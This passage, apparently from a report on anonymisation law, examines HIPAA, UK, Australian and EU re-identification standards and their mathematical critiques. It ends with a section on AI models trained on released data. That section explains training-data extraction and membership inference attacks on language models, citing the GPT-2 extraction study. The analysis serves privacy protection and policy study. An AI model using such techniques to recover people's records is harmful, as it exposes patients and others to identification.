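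Suppose that more than 20,000 people live in postcodes beginning with 904. Treating postcodes like ZIP codes, the hospital could publish its eight stays in this form:

| Stay | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1951 | F | 904 | Hip fracture |
| 2 | 1958 | F | 904 | Pneumonia |
| 3 | 1951 | M | 904 | Heart attack |
| 4 | 1955 | M | 904 | Type 2 diabetes |
| 5 | 1984 | F | 904 | Depression |
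| 6 | 1984 | F | 904 | Depression |
| 7 | 1987 | M | 904 | Appendicitis |
| 8 | 1983 | M | 904 | Kidney stones |

In an area with 20,000 residents, an average of 125 people share each combination of birth year and sex, so a stranger with the electoral roll cannot confidently name anyone from those details alone. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cites an estimate that birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of Americans, or more than 100,000 people.

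But six of the eight patients have a combination of birth year and sex that nobody else in the table shares. Tom's colleague, who knows that Tom was in this hospital, needs only his year of birth to find stay 4 and learn that he has diabetes. Anna's acquaintance still learns that she had depression. The earlier version, which gave decades of birth instead of years, at least hid Tom from his colleague.

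Safe Harbor would have prohibited the service dates and patient codes in the Australian medical bills. HHS also treats a hash made without a secret key, like New York's taxi codes, as an identifier. But Safe Harbor does not require the holder to remove doctors' names.

The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS interprets actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails this condition if it knows that a record describes a former president of the state university, or a multiple birth that made the news. It does not fail merely because it has read research on re-identification, since HHS does not expect it to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills. A hospital that knows what AI agents can do with redacted interviews may therefore still rely on the checklist.

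Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining de-identification* that a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition would fail the test. Under HHS's interpretation, it would fail only if the clinic realises that the condition identifies the patient.

HIPAA also does not cover many public bodies. It applies to health care providers that bill electronically, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their transactions, so it does not bind a state agency that only collects hospital records. Washington State's file, which included five-digit ZIP codes and months of discharge, would not have met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard.

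### An expert's judgement

Under HIPAA's other route, someone experienced in statistical de-identification must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This can let the holder keep dates or locations that Safe Harbor would remove. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular qualification, but the expert must document the analysis, and HHS can ask to see it.

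HHS suggests considering how stable a fact is, how easily someone could find it next to a name, and how well it distinguishes people. A birth date is risky on all three counts. A blood glucose reading may be unique, but it changes from test to test and rarely appears with a name outside health care. The cost of getting records with names also matters. HHS noted that North Carolina gave away its voter list while Wisconsin charged more than $15,000, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina.

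This reasoning works best when the expert knows who will receive the data. The holder can make the recipient sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone, though HIPAA does not require one. The expert can also approve two versions of a file, one with detailed ages and one with detailed locations, if the recipient cannot merge them. With an open file, nobody has to sign an agreement, and the anticipated recipients include insurers, for whom $15,000 is a small expense.

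### What an intruder could do

UK law, like the GDPR, tests whether a person could be identified by the means reasonably likely to be used. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its guidance on anonymisation on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The ICO has been reviewing the guidance since a new data law passed in June 2025.

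The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells publishers to test whether a "motivated intruder" would be likely to identify people in the data. This person is reasonably competent, searches the internet and public records, and may advertise for information or question people who know the target. The ICO lists AI chatbots among the intruder's tools. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher who wants to expose a weakness. If the data is valuable, publishers should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to commit crimes.

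The publisher also has to consider what acquaintances know. The ICO gives the example of an employee who recognises a colleague on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic. Tom's colleague is in much the same position, so the hospital probably could not treat the Safe Harbor table as anonymous in the UK if it put the table online. Under the ICO's guidance, however, a publisher need not consider purely hypothetical knowledge, and a lucky guess does not count as identification.

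Australia's Privacy Act applies to information about anyone who is "reasonably identifiable". The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) explains that a person is reasonably identifiable if someone could identify them from available information through reasonably achievable steps. This depends partly on who will have the data and what else they know. In doubtful cases, the OAIC advises agencies to treat the data as personal information.

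The results of such tests depend heavily on the kind of intruder the publisher assumes. Australia's Department of Health told the OAIC that it had applied a motivated intruder test to the medical bills. The department assumed a competent intruder without specialist skills, so the test missed the cryptographic attack that ended the release.

### Census confidentiality under Title 13

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything from which the data supplied by a particular person or business "can be identified". Unlike the other rules, this one has no qualifier such as "reasonably" or "very small". Staff who wrongfully disclose protected information face up to five years in prison.

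In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), two local governments wanted census address records to challenge their population counts. The Supreme Court held that the law protects the information people provide as well as their identities, and that the Census Bureau has no discretion to release that information. The Bureau therefore treats a table that reveals the race of the Asian woman in the earlier example as a breach, even though her neighbours can see it.

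Ruggles has argued that differential privacy goes far beyond what census law and precedent require. The strict reading also can't mean zero risk, because any detailed table reveals something about the people it counts, and the law requires the Bureau to supply detailed tables for drawing voting districts. The Bureau still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and since the Commerce Department's order it can't use noise to limit that risk.

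### How long a decision lasts

| Rule | Who decides before release | Does anyone have to check again? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | The data holder | No |
| HIPAA expert route | An expert, for the data holder | Only if the expert sets an end date |
| UK motivated intruder test | The publisher | Yes, regularly and when new attacks or datasets appear |
| Australia's "reasonably identifiable" | The publisher | No fixed schedule, but the answer can change |
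| Title 13 | The Census Bureau | No fixed schedule |

Some experts who certify data as de-identified under HIPAA set an end date on the certification because technology and public information change. When the date passes, HHS does not assume that files already released are unsafe. The data holder only needs an expert to check whether future releases require more protection.

The ICO gives the example of a researcher who asks a public authority every year for statistics about participants in a programme. The authority supplies them for three years but refuses in the fourth, because the programme has shrunk and press coverage has made people curious about who took part. The refusal protects the fourth-year participants, but the researcher still has the earlier figures. The ICO therefore advises particular care with public releases.

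### What the Australian regulators concluded

In March 2018 the Australian privacy commissioner ruled that doctors in the medical billing file were reasonably identifiable. The department had made the file available to anyone, so he assumed that some recipients would obtain the decoded provider numbers, and he saw no clear limit on what else they might know. The department had therefore disclosed personal information for a purpose the doctors would not have expected.

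He reached the opposite conclusion about patients, and considered the risk for any given patient extremely low. To identify one, an outsider would need to know about an unusual medical event or know the person's medical history in great detail, and the 10 percent sample would make the match hard to confirm. The OAIC nevertheless thought that the Melbourne researchers had probably identified a few patients.

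The ruling's findings on doctors and patients are hard to reconcile. For doctors, the commissioner considered the best-informed people who might download the file, but for patients he gave more weight to how rarely an attack would succeed. Insurers have the kind of full medical history he described. If researchers could identify even a few patients from news stories, the steps were evidently achievable for those patients. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, those few would make the whole file personal data.

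The commissioner found that the department had failed to protect the records from which it made the file. The department could not produce a formal decision to publish. Its only outside advice on its methods was a 2013 review of an earlier release of prescription data, and fewer than 20 approved clients were using that data in 2016. The investigation ended when the department gave a legally enforceable undertaking to address the problems. The commissioner doubted whether anyone could de-identify such a large and detailed file well enough for open release and still keep it useful.

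Victoria's privacy law uses a similar test, whether someone's identity "can reasonably be ascertained". In the Myki case, the transport agency argued that the file described its service, not its passengers, and that several people might share a card. OVIC reports that the deputy commissioner replied that every record still showed where somebody was at a particular moment.

The agency also objected that identifying passengers required outside information and could not be done with certainty. She rejected both points, partly because the 1983 law reform report behind the legal definition had said that information is personal if others can easily combine it with known facts to identify someone. She also considered who might want to search the file, such as suspicious spouses, stalkers and parents in custody disputes, and noted that nothing restricted their access.

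She concluded that the agency had disclosed personal information without permission and had not taken reasonable steps to protect it. The agency's privacy impact assessment stopped after the first part because staff had recorded that the file contained no personal information. Nobody repeated the assessment when the release grew from one year of trips to three and came to include card types. The agency and the premier's department, which sponsored the contest, each thought the other was managing the risk.

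The outcomes differed partly because of the data. The travel file covered most cards instead of a 10 percent sample, so matches were more reliable, and cardholders could start from their own trips. The Victorian regulator also gave more weight to what a well-informed acquaintance could do.

OVIC's *Myki incident*, a page for the public, describes the risk to cardholders as much lower now, because the trips are old and people can search only a limited travel history online. This makes it harder to start from one's own account, but someone could still use old tweets, as the Melbourne researchers did with Carbines.

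Queensland's information commissioner audited how two agencies managed privacy when publishing de-identified data, without waiting for a re-identification to occur. OIC Queensland's *Privacy and Public Data Audit Report* found both good practice and room for improvement. It recommends assessing each dataset together with the outside information available, and monitoring the risk after publication. Because the audit covered only two agencies, it can't show how common the weaknesses are.

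### Laws against re-identification

HIPAA generally does not stop an outsider who downloads a de-identified file from identifying the patients. According to Rijo, California requires businesses that hold de-identified data to promise publicly not to re-identify it and to bind every recipient by contract. These requirements do little to restrain a stranger who finds a government file online.

The main argument for making re-identification a criminal offence is that the offence would apply to people who never signed an agreement and let prosecutors act after the publisher has lost control of the data. It can also help data qualify as anonymous under the EDPB's draft guidelines.

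Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The penalty is a fine.

An Australian bill of 2016 would have made it an offence to re-identify anonymised personal data published by federal agencies, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The bill lapsed in 2019.

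In their guide for OVIC, the Melbourne researchers argue that a law against re-identification is either unnecessary or harmful. If nobody can re-identify the data, there is nothing to prohibit, and if re-identification is easy, the government and the people described in the data need to know. The claim that a ban is unnecessary is too strong, because some data is hard but not impossible to re-identify, and a ban might discourage the few people able to do it. The claim that a ban is harmful is more convincing, because it would catch researchers, who publish their results, more easily than insurers.

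The organisers of the Melbourne contest told participants that re-identifying the travel data was an offence, apparently with the federal bill in mind. The bill had not passed and would not generally have covered Victorian data, but such a warning can still discourage people from looking for faults.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it can exempt legitimate testing. UK law provides a defence for people who test de-identification in the public interest without intending to cause harm. They must report a successful re-identification to the regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. The Australian bill instead let a minister exempt organisations for research.

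The British safeguard is better for researchers, because they don't need permission from the government whose data they are testing. An exemption granted in advance would also not protect people who find a fault by chance, such as the contestant who came across a friend's trips in the Melbourne data. However, researchers prosecuted under the British law would still have to rely on a defence, and a cautious university may not want to take that risk.

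## Where the legal criteria and the mathematics disagree

The privacy laws of Europe, Britain and Australia cover data from which someone could identify a person, but they do not define in technical terms what a publisher has to prevent. European regulators have tried to fill this gap twice, with three criteria in 2014 and a revised version in 2026. The criteria are precise enough for mathematicians to test, and some of the results contradict the regulators' conclusions.

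### The three criteria in 2014 and 2026

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), from the EDPB's predecessor, names three risks:

- Singling out means isolating the records that identify one person. In the first version of the hospital table, Tom's birth date, sex and postcode did this.
- Linkability means being able to tell that two records concern the same person or group, whether in one dataset or in two.
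- Inference means deducing one value from others with significant probability, as Anna's acquaintance did with her diagnosis.

The opinion then rated common methods by whether each risk remained.

| Method | Singling out | Linkability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Adding noise | Remains | Possibly removed | Possibly removed |
| k-anonymity | Removed | Remains | Remains |
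| l-diversity | Removed | Remains | Possibly removed |
| Differential privacy | Possibly removed | Possibly removed | Possibly removed |

The opinion required a publisher whose method did not eliminate all of the risks to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly. It also treated detailed travel records as personal data for every recipient as long as anyone kept the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the SRB judgment.

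The EDPB's 2026 draft keeps the three ideas but defines them more narrowly:

- No Record Isolation: no person's record has a unique combination of values.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) summarises it.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data, and does not follow from general knowledge.

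PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* describes the draft's example of a board game shop that deletes names from its purchase records. If customers also list their games on a public website, and someone can match those lists to the records, the shop's data fails the No Linkage criterion.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, but data that fails one may be anonymous too. According to the law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, the publisher then has to investigate whether the failure makes it possible to single out or identify someone in practice. If someone can link a file to another dataset, for example, the publisher applies the three criteria again to the combined data.

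The hospital's 2-anonymous table, which gives decades of birth and shortened postcodes, shows why one criterion isn't enough. If diagnosis counts as one of the values, as the draft's wording suggests, the table fails No Record Isolation because of people like Tom. His row is unique, since he is the only man in the table born in the 1950s with diabetes, yet the table hides his diagnosis from his colleague. The table reveals Anna's diagnosis, but her row is identical to stay 5, so her case breaches No Inference rather than No Record Isolation.

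### Singling out as a mathematical test

The 2014 definition of singling out has a flaw, because an attacker can sometimes isolate a person without seeing any data. The computer scientists Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, calculate how often. Suppose a dataset describes n people picked at random from a population, and the attacker names a rule that fits one person in n. For 365 people, the rule could be "born on 15 March". The chance that a particular person fits it and the other n − 1 do not is (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). Any of the n people could be the one, so the chance that exactly one of them fits is

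n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

Someone who has seen no data can write a description that isolates exactly one person in a dataset of 365 people with a probability of about 37 percent, and this probability hardly changes for larger datasets. Cohen, Nissim and co-authors point out in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) that a law prohibiting all isolation would therefore be impossible to obey, even for an agency that published nothing.

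Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack only if its rule is too narrow to succeed by luck. If a rule fits a share w of the population, a blind guess isolates someone with probability n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1), which is roughly n × w when w is tiny. Their example of a narrow rule is a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. An attacker who isolated someone with rules like this one time in ten would succeed less often than the 37 percent a blind guesser can reach with a broader rule, but could only have done so by learning something from the release. A publishing method passes the test if nobody can use its output to isolate people with such narrow rules noticeably more often than a blind guesser would.

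k-anonymity fails, because the published file supplies the narrow rule. Suppose a hospital publishes a 5-anonymous file on 10,000 patients with dozens of columns, and the values that one group of five shares would fit only one person in a billion. The file gives years of birth but no birthdays. The attacker adds a condition that fits one person in five, such as a birthday on one of 73 chosen days. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets it is (1 − 1/5)^4, or 41 percent. The combined rule fits one person in five billion, and a blind guess that narrow would isolate one of the 10,000 patients about once in 500,000 attempts.

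Differential privacy passes the test. If a patient's record were missing from the data, the attacker's rule would fit that patient only by coincidence, with probability w. Including the record can raise this probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance of isolating any of the n patients is therefore at most n × w × e^ε. At ε = 1, this limit is about 1 in 180,000 for the same rule and 10,000 patients.

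The result holds for any fixed epsilon because Cohen and Nissim study what happens as datasets grow and the rules become ever narrower. For a particular file, an epsilon as large as the one used for the 2020 census can make the limit useless.

In 2014 the regulators rated k-anonymity as safe from singling out and differential privacy as only possibly safe, the reverse of the mathematical findings. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research that combines computer science and law, calls the finding on k-anonymity especially useful because it contradicts the regulators' rating. The regulators' caution about differential privacy is easier to defend, since they warned that a publisher might add too little noise or answer too many queries.

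Cohen and Nissim reject the argument that regulators are free to define singling out as whatever k-anonymity prevents. They object that no mathematical analysis supported the 2014 ratings, and that defining privacy by what a technique happens to do has already failed elsewhere, as with laws that equate privacy with deleting names. Their objection is sound, but their result does not show that every k-anonymous file is personal data. They test whether a method protects every dataset it might be applied to, whereas the legal test concerns one file held by a particular party.

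Their attack is also a weak threat by itself. The attacker isolates someone in about two out of five attempts but cannot tell which attempts succeeded, and the EDPB does not count a technique that leaves the attacker unsure whether it worked. Cohen and Nissim say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, because the test does not cover linkage or inference and assumes that people enter the dataset independently of each other.

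### Cohen's attacks on k-anonymised data

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) challenges the argument that k-anonymity works if the publisher treats every column as something an attacker might know. The attack relies on publishers trying to blur data no more than necessary. Suppose two patients have identical rows in a 2-anonymous file that withholds whether they smoke. If both smoked, or neither did, the hospital could have published that answer and still had two identical rows. So exactly one of them smokes, and anyone who knows whether one patient smokes can work out whether the other does.

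Cohen proves that this kind of reasoning can undo much of the blurring without outside information about any individual. For one fairly natural kind of data, in which records form clusters, an attacker can almost always recover detail in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of the records. For a more contrived kind, the attacker can recover every value in the file with a probability as close to certainty as desired. The same attacks also isolate many people at once with very narrow rules, and the attacker no longer has to guess which rules worked.

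These proofs show that k-anonymity guarantees nothing without assumptions about the data, and publishers seldom state those assumptions. The proofs are weak evidence about ordinary files, because the attacks work only if the publisher has blurred no record more than necessary. Cohen knows of no free anonymisation software that ensures this, and he left tests on actual software to others.

Cohen's third attack used real data, the records of 476,532 students that Harvard and MIT had published from their online learning platform, EdX. To comply with US student privacy law, specialists in statistics and computer science had made the file 5-anonymous separately for each of 17 combinations of columns, such as a student's sex, year of birth, country and number of forum posts in one course. When he combined all these columns, 33,925 students, or 7 percent, were unique. Many students had left questions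 blank, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 were unique even allowing for that.

An employer who reads a CV knows an applicant's certificates, education and rough age. Of the 16,224 students with certificates, 34 percent had a unique combination of such facts. Cohen paid about $120 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and searched for 135 students with unique records who had failed or dropped out of at least one course. He found three. Their profiles listed the courses they had passed, and the file also showed at least one that each had failed or dropped out of. He estimates that each match is 90 to 95 percent likely to be right, but his university's ethics board did not let him contact the students to check.

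Three out of 135 is a low rate, but Cohen depended on students having a LinkedIn profile that he could open, and an employer with many job applications would not need LinkedIn. The case also adds to the limited evidence on attacks against data that met an existing standard. El Emam and colleagues had found only two that succeeded, and the EdX team had followed official guidance and documented a low risk of re-identification.

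However, the EdX team had also made mistakes. It never checked its 17 combinations together, and the 2014 opinion already listed overlooked quasi-identifiers as a common error. The team did not even achieve 5-anonymity for the list of courses taken, which was unique for 245 students, probably because later deletions had broken up groups that were previously large enough. The attack is therefore better evidence that experts misapply k-anonymity than that k-anonymity fails when applied well.

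### Comparing results with and without one person

The 2026 version of the inference criterion comes much closer to the mathematics. When nobody can trace how a conclusion about a person was reached, for instance because opaque software produced it, the EDPB suggests anonymising the data twice, once with and once without the person's record. If the conclusion follows only from the version that includes the record, it relies on that person's data. If it follows equally well from both, it is knowledge about the population, and the publisher has not disclosed anything about the person.

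Differential privacy makes the same comparison, but it limits the difference and requires that limit to hold for every possible dataset. The clinic that rounds its HIV count to the nearest five shows why the second requirement matters. If the true count is 14 with a patient and 13 without, the clinic publishes 15 either way and passes the EDPB's comparison. If the count is 13 with the patient and 12 without, it publishes 15 or 10 and fails. Whether the same method passes therefore depends on the true count, which the clinic cannot control.

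The EDPB also doesn't say how large a difference is acceptable. Noise always leaves the two results slightly different, so the conclusion never follows equally well from both and rarely follows from only one. In a footnote, the EDPB says the data has to change an observer's belief "significantly" before the conclusion counts, but gives no figure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is in a clinic's data. The table shows how far differential privacy lets this estimate rise.

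| Epsilon | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Few people would call the first change significant or the last one insignificant. For changes in between, a publisher has to guess what its regulator will accept. The EDPB could give examples of acceptable and unacceptable values without fixing a universal limit. A single limit for all data would be crude, since a 62 percent suspicion matters more at an addiction clinic than at a rowing club.

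### Three mismatches

For any one holder, the GDPR treats data as either personal or anonymous, whereas the risk of identification varies by degrees. According to *Anonymization*, a 2024 review by Gadotti and colleagues, holders of anonymised data can typically keep it indefinitely, use it for any purpose and share it with anyone, without the consent of the people it describes. As a publisher adds less noise, the risk rises gradually, but at some point all the duties of the GDPR apply at once. A law has to draw a line somewhere, but because of this mismatch readers can learn very little from the legal label about how well a file protects the people in it.

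Publishers also judge releases one at a time, although the information in them accumulates. In one of the EDPB's examples, two company reports give only totals, but subtracting one from the other reveals an engineer's salary. The EDPB expects publishers to consider other available information, so the company should notice the problem if both reports are public. But whoever approved the first report may not have known a second would follow, and the next figure may come from a different organisation, as when Tom's insurer published its own table.

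Cohen and Nissim's test has the same weakness, because releases that pass it individually can fail it in combination. A single exact count passes. But if one count shows that exactly one person in a file was born on 15 March, further counts, such as the number of people born that day who are women or who have diabetes, each reveal one more fact about that person. After about 30 such counts, the description could fit one person in a billion. Cohen and Nissim regard this as a reason not to rely on their test alone. Differential privacy handles the problem better, because the epsilons of separate releases can be added together, but someone has to keep track of every release that covers the same people.

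A file's legal status can change after its release. If hackers leak an insurer's customer list in 2030, a matching file that a hospital correctly treated as anonymous in 2026 may become personal data, even for people who downloaded it years earlier. *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, criticises the EDPB for not explaining how often publishers must reassess their data or who is responsible once they have passed it on. With differential privacy, a leak elsewhere does not weaken the limit on how much the hospital's own release adds to a patient's privacy risk.

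### The lawyers' reply

Lawyers can answer that the GDPR considers the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, not every conceivable attack. A proof that someone could reverse an anonymisation method under special conditions therefore does not make a particular file personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Schrödinger's data* (2026), reads the draft as asking whether identification is realistic rather than theoretically possible. digidata describes the three criteria as warnings rather than automatic cut-offs, and welcomes the EDPB's view that a unique record does not by itself decide whether data is anonymous.

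Lewis Silkin and digidata both think the EDPB may still give too much weight to unlikely attackers. Lewis Silkin questions whether the draft goes further than the Court did in *Breyer*, and digidata wants clearer rules on when a publisher has to consider groups such as foreign intelligence agencies.

The reply is convincing against some of the mathematical results. Neither Cohen and Nissim's 41 percent attack nor Cohen's contrived datasets would justify treating an ordinary hospital file as personal data. The reply is also convincing when a publisher knows who will receive the data and can control how they use it.

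For open data it is much weaker, because the publisher has to predict what everyone will do for as long as copies exist. Publishers have predicted this badly, as the Australian medical bills and the Melbourne travel data showed. Theoretical attacks can also become practical. Dinur and Nissim published their reconstruction theorem in 2003, and by 2018 the US Census Bureau had reported reconstructing records from its own tables. Since the GDPR requires publishers to consider technological developments, a published proof that a method can fail should count as a warning, even before anyone has carried out the attack on real data.

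The 2024 review describes this as a debate between formalists, who want rigorous definitions that hold in any context, and pragmatists, who think anonymisation works only if publishers consider the context and add safeguards such as contracts and access controls. It recommends combining formal methods with tests against known attacks. This is good advice for publishers of counts and totals, especially when they choose an epsilon too large to guarantee much privacy.

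The advice is less useful to an agency that wants to publish individual histories, such as medical bills or tram trips. The review concludes that it is generally hard, if not impossible, to release such records in a form that is both private and useful.

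## What changes when released data is used to train AI models

An AI developer that downloads a government file is at first like any other user the publisher can't identify, but it then combines the file with other material and trains a model that millions of people may query.

### From the portal to the model

Companies train generative AI models on large collections of web pages and datasets. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft on the automated copying of online content, list open-data portals and public registers among the sources. The Board adopted it on the same day as its draft on anonymisation.

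Suppose the hospital puts its eight stays online with full birth dates and postcodes, and such a program copies the file. The developer removes formatting and duplicates, discards text that looks low-quality, and stores the rest with billions of other documents. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of this material. A program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. After a huge number of these steps, whatever the model has learned from the hospital's file is spread across its weights and mixed with what it has learned from other documents.

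The hospital then learns that outsiders can identify Tom, and it withdraws the file. By then there may be a raw copy, a cleaned copy, copies in a collection that other companies use, and several trained models. Withdrawing the file changes none of these, and neither would correcting it. Australia's medical bills were online for 38 days, and a scraping program can copy a file in one visit.

Under the draft, a company that scrapes data is in principle not responsible for what another company does with it, so a patient who wants a record removed has to approach each holder separately. The EDPB advises developers to note when they collected each item, which shows how old a record is but doesn't update it.

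Deleting a file from a server is easy, but the EDPB acknowledges that nobody can easily delete personal data from a model after training. The developer can train a new model without the file, which is very expensive for a large model, or filter the existing model's answers, which hides the information without removing it. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the EDPB's draft unusually candid about this limit and about the fact that developers may not always know what they have collected.

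### Memorisation and extraction

A model mostly learns general patterns, such as which illnesses are common in older men. It can also memorise particular passages from its training data and reproduce them. Getting a model to reproduce these passages is called training data extraction.

An attacker who knows Tom's birth date, sex and postcode could type the beginning of his row and let the model complete it. If the model adds "type 2 diabetes", it may have memorised the row, or it may have predicted the illness because it is common among men his age. To tell the difference, someone would have to train a second model without Tom's row and see whether it gives the same answer with as high a probability.

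An attacker with no particular target can have a model generate a large amount of text and pick out the passages to which it assigns unusually high probabilities. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers selected 1,800 passages and confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. This one-in-three rate measures how often their guesses were right, not how much of the training data they recovered. GPT-2 was also much smaller than current models, so the experiment shows that extraction is possible but not how much training data a current model would reveal.

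The finding applies best to government text that resembles ordinary web pages, such as court judgments and press releases. Models are more likely to memorise passages that occur many times in the training data, which is why the EDPB suggests removing duplicates as one safeguard. Legal databases and newspapers often copy judgments, so a name that a court forgot to redact may appear in many places. Repetition isn't essential, though, as some of the personal details extracted from GPT-2 came from a single document.

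A model is less likely to memorise a row in a large table, because the row usually appears once among millions of similar rows, and a developer may filter out tables of numbers as poor-quality text. Memorisation is more likely if a company trains a small model only on medical bills, because the model would probably be trained on the same histories several times, and each history is long and distinctive. The GPT-2 experiment did not test either case.

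The Swiss court experiment offers some direct evidence about government text. Small models trained on Swiss legal texts or news named almost nobody, while GPT-4 identified the people in most of a small set of hand-picked cases once it could search relevant articles. The researchers already knew those people could be identified, so the two results aren't comparable, but they suggest that access to documents matters more than what a model retains from training.

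### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer used it to train a model. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to passages from their training data, so the attacker measures the probability the model assigns to the record. If it is above some threshold, the attacker flags the record as training data.

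As with the attacks on online posts, the attacker's success depends heavily on how many of the people tried have records in the training data. Suppose the test flags 20 percent of the records that were in the training data and 1 percent of those that were not.

| Records tried that were in the training data | Flagged records that were in it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
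| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

A developer could therefore truthfully report that an attack is 95 percent reliable in a balanced laboratory test, even though an attacker who tried it on a whole town would be wrong about nearly everyone it identified as being in the training data. If the training data included a sample of one in ten people, like the Australian bills, the same attack would be right about roughly two in three of the people it identified.

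As long as the file is online, there is little point in attacking the model, because anyone can open the file. Extraction and membership inference attacks matter more after the publisher has withdrawn the data, or if the developer received data that was never public. They can also matter while the file is online, because Tom's colleague, who may never think of downloading hospital statistics, may well type Tom's details into a chatbot.

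### Why AI developers are unusual recipients

Most people who download a government file have little other data to match it against. A large AI developer may hold news archives, forum posts, personal websites, professional profiles and, if it runs a chatbot, its customers' messages. To re-identify people, Lermen and colleagues needed anonymous texts full of clues, a large pool of named candidates and a capable model to compare them. A developer may have all three on its own computers.

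Under the SRB ruling, a file's legal status can differ from one holder to another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people in it. A company with a copy of much of the web is far more likely to be able to do this than Deloitte, the recipient in that case. The same hospital file could therefore be anonymous for a small software firm and personal data for an AI developer.

The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, so developers have a weak argument if they say they have no interest in identifying patients. A better argument is that a huge collection of web text doesn't help identify a patient nobody has written about, such as a woman whose pneumonia is never mentioned online. The same is probably true of most hospital patients, but some mothers announce their children's births and some footballers' operations make the news. Under the standard in the anonymisation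 draft, a few such people would be enough to make the whole file personal data for the developer.

Data can also become personal for a holder that is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people in it. If a model reproduces rows from the hospital's file, the developer is arguably giving those rows to its users, some of whom know Tom. This argument depends on whether the model has memorised the rows, which outsiders can't easily check.

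Models can also answer questions about named people. The EDPB is concerned that people may censor themselves if a model, especially one with web search, can identify those who meant to write anonymously. Even without memorising a record, a model may combine a redacted judgment with a news story and give the user a name. That name may be wrong. In the earlier example, Paul was the only man on the electoral roll who matched the appendicitis patient, but the patient could have been an unregistered neighbour. That mistake does limited harm on one attacker's laptop, but a chatbot can repeat it to everyone who asks about Paul. The EDPB therefore applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to personal data in a model's output as well as its training data.

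### When a model itself is anonymous

A developer has far more duties after training if the model contains personal data, because the GDPR then applies to storing the model, running it and giving it to others. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data, because their weights are numbers that represent how fragments of words relate to each other and don't include any individual's record.

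The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule. Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, sets a two-part test for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of a user obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, must both be insignificant. As with datasets, the assessment covers all the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators decide case by case, and developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence of how they selected the data, limited memorisation and tested the model against attacks.

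Under the opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Suppose a hospital publishes a file that it wrongly believes to be anonymous, and a developer trains a model on it without a legal basis. The patients can complain about the training and the remaining copies of the file. Whether they can also object to the model's continued use depends on whether the model is anonymous.

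In its 2026 anonymisation draft, the EDPB treats AI models and synthetic data as aggregates that represent correlations in the original data instead of the data itself. Someone may still draw a conclusion about a particular person by prompting the model with facts about them. If a model answers that a man of Tom's age with certain prescriptions probably has diabetes, it is using general medical knowledge, just as the bank in the earlier example used what it learned from old loans. But if the answer depends on Tom's own record, the model fails the No Inference criterion.

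Nobody can trace an answer through billions of weights, so the natural test is the EDPB's suggestion of comparing results with and without the person's record. An agency could do this with a small model or a synthetic dataset for the patients it considers most exposed. Doing it with a large model would mean repeating a very expensive training run for each person tested, so developers have to rely on simulated attacks. A failed attack is little evidence that the next one will fail too. Alternatively, developers can train with differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model.

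A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter answers, limit the number of questions and watch for attacks. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and attack it without these restrictions, and the developer cannot take the model back, just as the hospital cannot take back its file.

### What the scraping draft asks of developers

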